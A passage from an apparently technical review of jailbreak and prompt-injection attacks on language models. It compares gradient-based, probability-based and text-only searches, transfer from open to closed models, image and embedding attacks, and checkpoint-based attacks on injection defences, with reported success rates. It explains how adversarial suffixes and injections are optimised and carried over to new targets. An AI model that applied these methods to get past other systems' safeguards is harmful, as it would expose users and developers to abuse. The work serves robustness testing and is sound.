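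BEAST also used token probabilities and never succeeded on Llama 2, so this access is evidently not enough without a good search. The persuasive rephrasing method that Andriushchenko and colleagues cite needed no probabilities and succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 with ten tries, so the table does not show that text-only attacks on this model must do badly. The results for PAIR and TAP also depend on the models used to write their attacks.

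Token probabilities help most when the tester searches token by token, because most single swaps have effects too small to see in the text. A tester with text alone would need roughly 4,000 replies to each version to notice that the chance of the quiz assistant giving the answer had risen from 0.1% to 0.4%. TAP avoids this problem by making larger changes and using a judge that credits partial progress. That was enough for it to beat an attack on agents that had both probabilities and gradients.

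So token probabilities look more valuable than gradients for automatic token searches, but the evidence does not show that every tester needs token probabilities. A tester who has a strong attacker model and sees only the target's text output may get further than one who has full access and uses an ordinary token search.

### Uninformative gradients or weak optimisers

Supporters of gradient access can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion. The tests with and without gradients used models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and all the gradient attacks were versions of GCG. The tests show that GCG uses gradients poorly, but the gradients may still hold useful information that a better optimiser might extract.

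GCG did much better than stripped-down gradient-free methods on *Claudini*'s random-token task, which gives this reply some support. Gradients may help more when the target is a meaningless sequence that no persuasive sentence could get the model to produce.

Earlier attacks on text also give reason for caution. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two existing white-box attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce one to three tokens of toxic text. When the adversarial tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna.

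To check whether the attacks had failed on Vicuna because it was robust, Carlini and his co-authors built test cases where they knew a working input existed, because they could find it by brute force. The existing attacks failed to find these inputs too. They concluded that the attacks were too weak to distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one, and predicted that better attacks on text would come. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month, and it broke Vicuna easily.

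This episode is a good reason not to treat one optimiser's failure as final, but it is weaker evidence for the usefulness of gradients than it first appears. GCG beat the very similar AutoPrompt by considering token swaps at every position, which a random search can also do. The 2023 results may mean that the earlier search was weak, regardless of what guided it.

The gradient could help more or less on larger models. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three models and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 39.9% to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B. The team thinks larger models have more uneven loss surfaces, which would make the gradient's linear estimate less reliable. But the models came from three different developers, so size was not the only difference. The search was also small.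 It tried 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, which is less than a tenth of the forward runs in the original GCG experiments. The low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search stopped too early.

The same team tried to make GCG rely less on the steepest gradient direction. Their variant draws tokens at random, with higher probability for those with more favourable gradients, and sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by the judge that looks for refusal wording, but made no clear difference when GPT-4o was the judge. The team calls these results preliminary.

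Some of the difficulty probably lies in text itself, and a better optimiser would not remove it. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) compares attacks on a model's internal activations with attacks on its input tokens. The token attack tried every vocabulary entry at each position instead of relying on a gradient's linear estimate, so gradient errors could not have weakened it. Each input token still controlled far less than one token of output, which was not true of the attacks on activations. However, the search fixed its tokens one after another, so it could have missed combinations that work better.

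For a tester choosing a method today, comparisons of attacks with and without the gradient matter more than what a future optimiser might do. On small models, current token searches work almost as well without the gradient. A developer who relies on this is still assuming that nobody will find a much better way to use gradients while the model is in service. Developers of large closed models already have the weights, so they could reduce the uncertainty by running GCG with and without the gradient on their own systems.

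### Embeddings, images and sound

In an embedding attack, the tester alters the numbers that represent the tokens and never has to convert the result back into text. These changes can be small, so the objection that tokens are too far apart does not apply. In the worked example above, the tester could stop a quarter of the way to the new token, where the loss was lowest.

Ciosek's team ran this kind of attack on the same three models as their GCG tests, using only requests that the models normally refused. Ten steps of projected gradient descent succeeded on 72.1% of the requests to Qwen2.5-3B with exact gradients, but only 18.7% with predicted gradients. The success rate fell from 49.3% to 15.4% on Llama 2 7B and from 35.6% to 3.9% on Qwen3-4B. A similar approximation had made no measurable difference to GCG. The team suspects that small errors add up from one step to the next. Consistent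 with this, the success rate of a simpler, one-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B fell less, from 24.5% to 11.6%. These results are the best evidence that gradients carry useful information about language models, and that much of it is lost when the attacker has to choose whole tokens.

Gradients may not be essential even when the attacker can alter a model's embeddings. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that changes embeddings at random and computes no gradients. The paper reports that this attack converges faster than a gradient-guided search over embeddings and works better than another recent method that needs gradients. The attacker must still be able to alter the embeddings, which users of a hosted chatbot normally can't do. The method therefore needs access to the model's internals but not to its gradients, and people arguing about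 white-box testing often treat these two kinds of access as the same.

An embedding attack is a realistic threat to open models because their users control every part of the program. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), for example, assumes that the model's weights are open. For a hosted model, the attack is at most a stress test of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend.

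Embedding attacks may be a poor guide to fixing the weaknesses that text attacks exploit. *SecPO* (2026) reports an experiment that used embedding attacks to train Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct against prompt injection. The researchers tried six configurations, each with five or ten steps of gradient-guided attack per training example. Injections then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time on a standard test, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text injections. The embedding attacks were short, and longer ones might have made better training material.

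Images are different, because anyone who can upload a picture can choose its pixels. In a typical model that accepts images, an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another component converts those numbers into embeddings for the language model. An attacker can compute a gradient from the wording of the reply back to each pixel. Projected gradient descent then works much as it does on an image classifier, except that the loss measures how unlikely the model is to write the attacker's chosen text.

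In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used gradients to alter the images given to open models that accept both images and text. The altered images easily made the models produce toxic text they would normally avoid, whereas existing gradient attacks on text had mostly failed against Vicuna. A tester who used only those text attacks would have missed a serious weakness. These were early models, and the result does not show how well current ones resist. But gradients worked because a pixel can change by a small amount, which is still true. The same reasoning should apply to models that accept speech, since the numbers in a sound recording can also be changed slightly.

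An attacker who wants to use such a picture against a closed model has no access to its gradients. The attacker can estimate them from the model's scores, which typically takes hundreds to thousands of forward runs per example, according to Ciosek and colleagues. The other option is a transfer attack from an open model.

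## How often do attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

If attacks built on open models reliably worked on closed ones, testers could use the open models' gradients and would have little reason to ask developers for white-box access. Zou and colleagues suggested this might be possible in 2023, when suffixes built on small open models also worked on several commercial ones. Later experiments have mostly found that attacks transfer between closely related models but seldom work on the strongest closed ones.

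### One experiment, several success rates

Zou and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that lowered the loss for 25 harmful requests on two sizes of Vicuna at once. They ran this search twice from different random starts, and a third time with two sizes of Guanaco, another open model, added. They joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth, then tested all four on five closed models with 388 new requests.

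| What the team sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

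The success rate on GPT-4 therefore ranges from 24% to 47%, depending on the counting rule. The 34.5% is slightly inflated, because the team picked the better of two suffixes after seeing the results. In the last row, the attacker gets up to four tries at each request, so it isn't comparable with the rows above it. PaLM 2's 66.0% allows even more tries, up to 32 replies per request, because the team drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

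The suffixes evidently tended to break the same requests, so the extra ones helped less than they would have if their successes had been independent. Three of the four have known success rates on GPT-4, and independent attacks with those rates would have broken 1 − (0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758), or about 65%, of the requests even without the fourth. All four together broke 46.9%. Further suffixes of this kind would probably have added less and less.

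The paper also reports different figures for its main result. The table gives 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, the text gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction gives up to 84% for both. On GPT-4, the table and the text differ by about 26 requests. The table is the safer source because it shows which attack produced each figure.

All the targets were 2023 models, and Zou's team told the models' developers about the attack before publishing it. The figures show that attacks can transfer, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens now.

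### Inconsistent transfer between open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how general the 2023 result was. They focused on 13 open models, because the developer of a closed model might have blocked the published attack or added filters without telling anyone. They built three suffixes on each of the surrogate sets that had worked in 2023. They then measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the attack's success rate, using Llama Guard to judge the replies.

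The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B-chat and one version of Starling 7B, but suffixes from some of the surrogate sets carried over to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B. The difference seemed to depend mostly on the models' safety training. The resistant models had preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of several replies, while the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate examples of good replies. There were exceptions, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety but still resisted some of the suffixes. The test favoured the attack in one respect, because it used the same requests that the suffixes had been optimised on.

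Meade and colleagues also built suffixes on the resistant models. These didn't transfer reliably to other models, or even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction. But the GCG search often failed even on the model it was run on. Suffixes built on Llama 2 13B produced an average gain of only 4 percentage points on that same model, and two of the three suffixes built on both versions together got no harmful replies from either. Some of the apparent failure to transfer is therefore GCG's failure to find a good attack.

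The two teams disagree less than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. Meade's team also found that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, though it saw little transfer to GPT-4. It disputes only that GCG finds suffixes capable of breaking the resistant models in most runs, not that such suffixes exist. Part of the difference again comes from how the teams counted successes. Zou's team reported the best suffix, or any success among several, which indicates what a persistent attacker might achieve, while Meade's team reported the average of three suffixes, a guide to what a tester can expect from one run. The average matters more to a tester who wants to treat a failed transfer as evidence of robustness, because if most runs fail even on weak models, one more failure is very little evidence.

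### From Qwen to newer closed models

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues measured transfer to much newer models. They took the prompt injections that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 pairs of user task and harmful goal, ran six trials of each injection, and checked the results with AgentDojo's programs.

| Target | Single-task injections | Share of source success | Multi-task injections | Share of source success |
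|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 4% | Below 2% each | Below 5% |

The "share" columns divide an attack's success rate on the target by its success rate on the source, to measure how well it transfers separately from how well it worked on the source. For Qwen3-32B and single-task injections, the share is 24.7 ÷ 61.3, or 40%. Multi-task injections transferred better by this measure, although their success rate on the source was lower. An injection that has to work on many tasks probably depends less on the quirks of any one task, and perhaps also less on the quirks of the model.

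All these rates are higher than an attacker would get on tasks chosen at random, because Hofer's team only used task pairs on which the search had produced a working injection for Qwen3-4B. On all 80 pairs, single-task GCG had succeeded 23.0% of the time. If the same 40% of that rate had carried over to Qwen3-32B, the attack would have succeeded there about 9% of the time. Real attackers can also select injections by testing them on their own copy of the surrogate, but they would have no working injection for the tasks on which the search failed. The 24.7% is therefore the chance that a working attack carries over, and the share of tasks an attacker could break is lower.

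Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to transfer. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the surrogate, yet the injections kept 40% to 62% of their success on it, compared with almost none on GPT-5-mini. Hofer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on whether the two models come from the same family, with similar designs and training. However, they used only one small surrogate, and acknowledge that optimising on several together might improve transfer to other families. The closed models also date from 2025, and it's unclear whether the gap will persist as open models catch up.

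Attacks written by people against Qwen have also failed to transfer to closed models. Hofer and colleagues cite Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena contest, in which none of the 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on any closed model. If those attacks were independent samples, the true transfer rate would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. They probably weren't independent, since participants tended to reuse their own ideas, so the limit should be somewhat higher.

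### Higher rates from a search without gradients

Nurlanov and colleagues report much higher transfer rates on some closed models with an attack that computes no gradients, even on the surrogates. RAILS-T, the transfer version of their random search, had transfer rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini Pro 1.5, with up to 20 prompts per request.

Leaving out the gradient made it easier to combine different surrogates. GCG's gradient has one entry for each vocabulary token, so GCG can add up the gradients of several models only if they share a vocabulary. RAILS-T needs only a loss from each model. It converts each candidate suffix to text, tokenizes the text separately for each surrogate, and adds up the losses, with more weight on the surrogates that it has not yet broken.

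| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

No single set of surrogates produced all three headline figures. The set that did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, and the set that reached 22.0% there did worse on the other two. An attacker would have had to try both sets on the target to know which worked better. The test also appears to have used only 41 requests, since every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/41. The difference between 12.2% and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo would then be five successes against nine.

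The targets were old when the paper appeared in January 2026. Both OpenAI models were versions from November 2023, and a success rate of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't show how well the attack would work on GPT-5. The paper compares RAILS-T with transferred GCG attacks, which reached 53.5%, 19.5% and 12.5% on the same three models. But RAILS-T could send up to 20 prompts, while Nurlanov's team describes GCG as a single-shot method, and this may explain some of the gap. Surrogates clearly helped against these models, but the comparison provides no evidence that the help came from gradients on the surrogates.

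### What makes an attack transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers had already found that attacks on image models transfer unusually well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. But the RAILS-T results count against this explanation, because Vicuna tied with Llama 3 as the worst single surrogate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 points behind Qwen. The two teams used different versions of Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so the question isn't settled.

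Vicuna may also be a poor surrogate because it is easy to break. RAILS needed 12 steps on average to find its first working suffix for Vicuna and 173 for Llama 2. A suffix that barely works on Vicuna could easily fail on a stricter model.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found some support for this idea in the models' internal states. For each of four small open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, then tried the resulting suffixes on other requests. They also computed each model's refusal direction, which is its average internal state on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the internal state makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones.

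For each pair of request and suffix, they calculated how far the suffix pushed the model away from refusing:

push = *a* · *v* − *a′* · *v*

Here *v* is the refusal direction, *a* is the internal state after the request alone, and *a′* is the internal state after the request with the suffix. If *a* · *v* is 5 when a child asks the quiz assistant for an answer, and *a′* · *v* is 2 when the child adds a suffix, the push is 3. In three of the four models, push predicted success better than anything else in the analysis. In the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the request alone pointed towards refusal mattered more. The similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was built for made little difference.

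Most of these tests moved a suffix from one request to another within one model. Ball and colleagues report transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes built on Llama, the harder of the two to break, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's worked on Llama. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other factors at their averages. Too few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama to show what predicted success.

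Suffixes may transfer better from strict models to lax ones than the reverse because a suffix that works on a strict model is stronger than a lax one requires. This asymmetry makes it harder to attack a closed model through a small open surrogate, since the target will usually be the stricter of the two. The low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this pattern. However, a strict surrogate isn't enough, since Meade's team built suffixes on resistant models and still found no reliable transfer to others.

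Ball and colleagues also tested whether push causes success, by changing GCG's loss to reward it. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate only from 1.4% to 2.1% (from 552 to 855 out of 40,000), and they ran this test within one model. An attacker can optimise push on a surrogate, but measuring it on the closed target would require access to its internal states.

Using several surrogates often helps, but not always. With RAILS-T, the best single surrogate reached a 31.7% success rate on Gemini Pro 1.5, and combining three raised this to 51.2%. On GPT-4 Turbo, no pair of surrogates beat Llama 2 alone. In 2023, adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. Some of the drop on GPT-4 may be due to chance, because 34.5% is the better result from two suffixes and 29.1% is the result from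 a single suffix.

A search can also fit its surrogates too closely. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model they were built on, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. In a 500-step search by Zou and colleagues, success on closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse. So a tester who optimises as hard as possible on the surrogate may produce a weaker attack on the target. The tester can find the best stopping point by trying suffixes on the target during the search, but then the attack depends on queries to the target as well as gradients on the surrogate.

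Attacks in plain language may transfer better than gibberish, since every model has learned the same languages. Zou's team had the informal impression that suffixes optimised on several models and requests tended to contain more recognisable phrases. The evidence from agents is mixed. Hofer's team compared the readable TAP injections that succeeded on each model, but didn't test them on other models. Claims of authority, which had fooled Qwen3-4B, mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary parts of a document, or like a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task.

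The simulation template from the Arena contest worked on nine models, but its author could test it directly on leading models and adjust the wording to suit them. Readable wording may help an attack transfer, but it doesn't make up for a surrogate that is much less robust than the target.

### Why image attacks often fail to transfer

Gradient attacks on images work well when the attacker has the target's weights, so a tester without them might build the images on an open model instead. In 2024, separate teams led by Schaeffer and Rando tried this with open models that accept both images and text. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), images that jailbroke one model had little or no effect on others, even when optimised on eight models at once. This was surprising because altered images do transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks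 sometimes transfer between language models.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attack acts. An attack in input space changes what the model receives, while one in representation space changes the numbers the model computes from it. Models may respond to inputs in similar ways while storing information quite differently.

Two tiny models can compute the same pair of numbers from every input but store them in opposite orders. If the first model outputs the number in its first slot and the second outputs the number in its second slot, they always give the same answer, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first slot in each model raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

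In the paper's general version, the first model is *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the list of internal numbers and *w* gives their weights in the output. The second model computes the same function from internal numbers that a matrix *Q* has rearranged. A change δ to the internal numbers shifts the first model's output by *w* · δ and the second model's by *w* · *Q*δ. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of the best attack's effect on the second model is about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the first. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. The team acknowledges that real networks differ in more complicated ways than a random rotation.

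Its experiments with language models mostly fit the theory. The researchers optimised 80 embeddings to jailbreak one model, but these almost never worked on independently developed models with internal states of the same length. They did work across 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model that the team had fine-tuned on different data, and whose internal states had stayed very similar. These results support the idea that attacks transfer easily within a model family. They also mean that the embedding attacks described earlier are of little use against a closed model unless the tester has access to a closely related one.

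In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues used GCG to build text suffixes on pairs of models that accept images and text, then tried each suffix on 14 other models. A single suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Suffixes tended to do better on models built around the same language model as the surrogates. The choice of image-processing component made little difference, as expected, because the test included no images.

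The team argues that the real input to these models is text, so the theory doesn't predict that image attacks will transfer, even though pixels look like inputs. A separate component, the projector, turns the picture into embeddings, and each model's projector does this differently. Altering a picture is therefore more like changing the language model's internal numbers. When the researchers skipped the projector and optimised the embeddings directly, the attacks transferred, which suggests that the projector was the obstacle.

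This account fits the results, but it requires treating pixels as inputs in an image classifier and as something closer to internal numbers in a language model. It also covers only models with a separate projector. Rando's team had found the same lack of transfer in Chameleon, a family of models that process images and text together from the start, and Gupta and colleagues can only suggest that a similar mismatch is responsible.

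These failures involved open models, so they don't show that closed models are safe from transferred images. Gupta and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hu and colleagues on transferable attacks against black-box models that accept images. Still, surrogates may be least dependable for image attacks, where direct gradient access is most useful. A developer who has tested a model only with images made for other models hasn't tried the attack most likely to work, which uses the model's own gradients.

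### What success and failure prove

A transferred attack that gets a harmful reply from a closed model is direct evidence of a weakness, however the attacker made it, because any customer could have sent the same input. The tester first has to read the reply and check that the model refuses the plain request, since GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the 2023 requests without any suffix. The rate of successes that pass both checks is a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is to someone with the same number of tries.

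An attack can fail for many reasons besides the model's robustness. The search may have produced a poor attack, the suffix may have been fitted too closely to the surrogate, or the developer may have blocked that particular string. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some of their requests before they reached the model.

A failed attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In the researchers' own follow-up, one of them took the requests for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work. The suffixes had also failed for about 98% of requests to Claude 2, but in at least one case the team succeeded by combining a suffix with a short hand-written exchange.

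GPT-5 is a more recent example. In Hofer and colleagues' main experiment, GCG injections built on open models succeeded on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. TAP, which queried GPT-5 directly, succeeded up to 4.7% of the time, and its multi-task injections broke 30% of the task pairs at least once in four attempts. A tester who tried only the transferred injections would have missed most of these weaknesses, though finding them didn't require gradients from GPT-5.

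A failed transfer attack is stronger evidence that the target lacks a weakness when the attack is more likely to exploit that weakness. As a rough example, suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has a certain weakness, and that the attack can't succeed without it. If the attack would exploit the weakness 40% of the time, as might happen when the surrogate and target are from the same family, one failure lowers the probability to 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%. If it would succeed only 2% of the time, one failure lowers the probability to 49.5%. More failures would lower it further, but attacks from the same surrogate tend to fail for the same reasons, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

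An open model is most useful as a surrogate when it is closely related to the target. Some companies build products by fine-tuning an open model and keep the result private. An outside tester can compute gradients on the original model, and attacks found there have a reasonable chance of working on the product. For a closed model with no closely related open model, a tester can use transferred attacks as a quick first check, but their failure is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

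## Do tests without inside access overstate robustness?

A test overstates robustness when a stronger test of the same system finds a higher attack success rate, and the size of the overstatement is the difference between the two rates. If a developer reports that attacks on the quiz assistant succeed 2% of the time, and another team later succeeds 60% of the time on the same quiz, the developer's test overstated robustness by 58 percentage points. Published research contains many gaps of this size. Nasr and colleagues raised attack success rates from near zero to above 90% for most of the 12 defences they tested.

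A large gap doesn't prove that the first testers needed gradients. They may have lacked access to the model, but they may also have ignored the defence, stopped too soon or made a mistake in their code. Comparing two teams' headline figures can't separate these causes, because more than one usually differs between the teams. Two studies of small open models report enough intermediate results to separate them roughly.

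### One attack, with and without contact with the defence

Chen and colleagues, who dropped the gradients from their white-box attack, tested four defences on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B-chat and Llama 3 8B-Instruct. The perplexity filter blocks improbable text. The other three defences add something to the prompt: examples of refusals (ICD), a reminder to behave responsibly (Self-reminder) or a string optimised to block jailbreaks (PAT). All four are deterministic, meaning they always treat the same input the same way. The team sent 50 harmful requests and measured robustness as the share of replies that contained a refusal phrase.

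In the test it calls black-box, the team prepared six kinds of attack without access to the defence, then tried them on the defended model. Robustness was mostly high. On Llama 3 it ranged from 82% to 100% across all the defences and attacks. Vicuna did worse, with a low of 24% for the perplexity filter against one attack. In the white-box test, the team ran the attack search through the whole defended system. Robustness fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence, and to 2% in the other.

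The team's attack, I²-GCG, is the only one in both tests, so it gives the fairest comparison. The table shows robustness first when the search ran on the undefended model, then when it ran on the defended system.

| Defence | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B-chat | Llama 3 8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ICD | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
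| PAT | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |

Gradients cannot explain these drops, because I²-GCG doesn't use them. Several of the other attacks in the black-box test, including GCG, did compute gradients, though only on the undefended model, and they produced higher robustness figures than I²-GCG did.

The difference was that in the black-box test, the attacker learned nothing from the defended system while building the attack. This amounts to a transfer attack with the undefended model as the surrogate, and a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. The test was weaker than black-box access allows, because any customer of the defended product could send a prompt, read the refusal and try again.

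It is unclear how much weaker, because the team did not test an attacker who could query the defended system without seeing inside it. I²-GCG needs the defended system's token probabilities and the exact way its software splits text into tokens. The team had to write special code for each model to reproduce that splitting correctly. An attacker who saw only text would have had neither, and might have got results anywhere between the two columns.

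In the team's experiment with the perplexity filter on Llama 3, running the search through the filter raised the attack's success rate from 8% to 88%. Allowing five times as many steps then raised it to 99.3%. The extra steps added less than including the filter did, but they could have added at most 12 points.

The white-box success rates are again probably too high because of the refusal-phrase judge. Chen and colleagues also point out that a defence can still be useful even if it shows no robustness in this test, since most real attackers know less than the test's white-box attacker.

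Attacks can also reduce harmful answers by spoiling the request. *SoK* compares models' answers to plain harmful requests with their answers after an attack has rewritten them. The small open model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to only 24.8% on average under attack. A tester who reported only the second figure would have made the model look much safer than it is with no attack. Testers can avoid this mistake without inside access by also sending the plain requests.

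### Stepping stones through a defence's training

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues at Imperial College London (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The designers of both defences had already run GCG, which uses gradients, on the finished models and reported that it rarely succeeded. Yang's team also gave its attacker checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during the defensive training.

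GCG depends heavily on where it starts. On a well-defended model, the usual starting suffix may be too far from a working one for the search to make progress. The new method, Checkpoint-GCG, first runs GCG on the undefended model until it finds a suffix that works, then starts the search on the next training checkpoint from that suffix. Training changes the model only slightly between checkpoints, so the suffix usually needs only a few changes. The method continues this way until it reaches the finished model. If the search stalls at one checkpoint, it carries its best suffix forward to the next.

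A rough calculation explains why this should help. Let *f*(*s*; θ) be the logarithm of the probability that a model with weights θ gives the attacker's chosen output when the injected text ends in suffix *s*. One step of training, with step size η and training loss ℓ, changes the weights from θ to θ′ and changes *f* by about

*f*(*s*; θ′) − *f*(*s*; θ) ≈ −η ∇*f* · ∇ℓ

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. Defensive training tends to make the right-hand side negative, so each step makes the attack less likely to succeed. But each step is small, so a suffix that worked before the step should almost work after it. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. It assumes that the best suffix changes gradually as the weights change. This is not guaranteed for text, because a search has to swap whole tokens.

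The team tested 50 cases for each combination of defence and model. An attack counted as a success if the reply began with the word that the injected text told the model to print, so scoring didn't depend on a judge that could make mistakes. The table lists the designers' figures first, then the results of three attacks that Yang's team ran. The "longer GCG" attack had as many steps for each case as Checkpoint-GCG used.

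| Defence and model | Designers' figure | GCG, 500 steps | Longer GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 4% | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 15% | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2 1.5B | – | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 1% | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2 1.5B | – | 32% | 32% | 84% |

All the attacks in the table used gradients through the finished model, so a lack of gradients cannot have caused the gaps.

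Some of the overstatement probably came from a coding error. Yang and colleagues found that the designers' code computed GCG's loss with one prompt template and measured success with another, so the search was optimizing for a slightly different problem from the one it was scored on. Chen's team found a similar mismatch in tokens. When Yang's team repeated the ordinary test against StruQ on Mistral, the success rate rose from 15% to 88%. The template may not account for the whole increase, because Yang's team also trained its own copies of the defended models, with some changes to fit its hardware. The team's paper also gives two success rates for ordinary GCG against StruQ on Llama 3, 26% in one place and 42% in another.

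Longer searches added 24 points for StruQ on Llama 3 and no more than 6 in any other row. Access to the checkpoints helped more, adding between 38 and 76 points in every row except StruQ on Mistral, where ordinary GCG had left little to gain.

Having more checkpoints also helped. In a separate test on 20 cases with SecAlign and Llama 3, the attack succeeded in all 20 cases with 102 checkpoints, in 10 cases with 19 checkpoints, and in four cases with 5 checkpoints. The 102-checkpoint version took about 3,100 steps per case, or roughly two and a half hours on the team's hardware. Several published improvements to GCG were much less effective against the same model. The best of them, including starting from a suffix that had worked on another case, reached a 16% success rate.

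So these results support giving testers more inside access, but specifically to checkpoints, which ordinary white-box access doesn't include. The checkpoints also helped BEAST, a search attack that uses no gradients. On 20 cases with SecAlign and Llama 3, BEAST never succeeded when it attacked the finished model directly, but succeeded 80% of the time when it went through the checkpoints. With so few cases, the true success rate with checkpoints could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

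### Whether real attackers could find the same weaknesses

Yang and colleagues argue that the final suffix works on the finished model however the tester found it, so a developer shouldn't dismiss these results as unrealistic just because outside attackers don't have its checkpoints. They also ran two tests to see whether attackers without the checkpoints could exploit the same weaknesses.

In one test, the attacker had only the weights of the undefended and defended models, and blended them to make substitutes for the checkpoints. A weight of 0.30 in the undefended model and 0.40 in the defended one becomes 0.35 in the halfway blend. The team made 51 blends of Llama 3 8B and its SecAlign version and used them as intermediate targets. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases. It requires the weights of both models, which attackers can often get for open models but not for closed ones.

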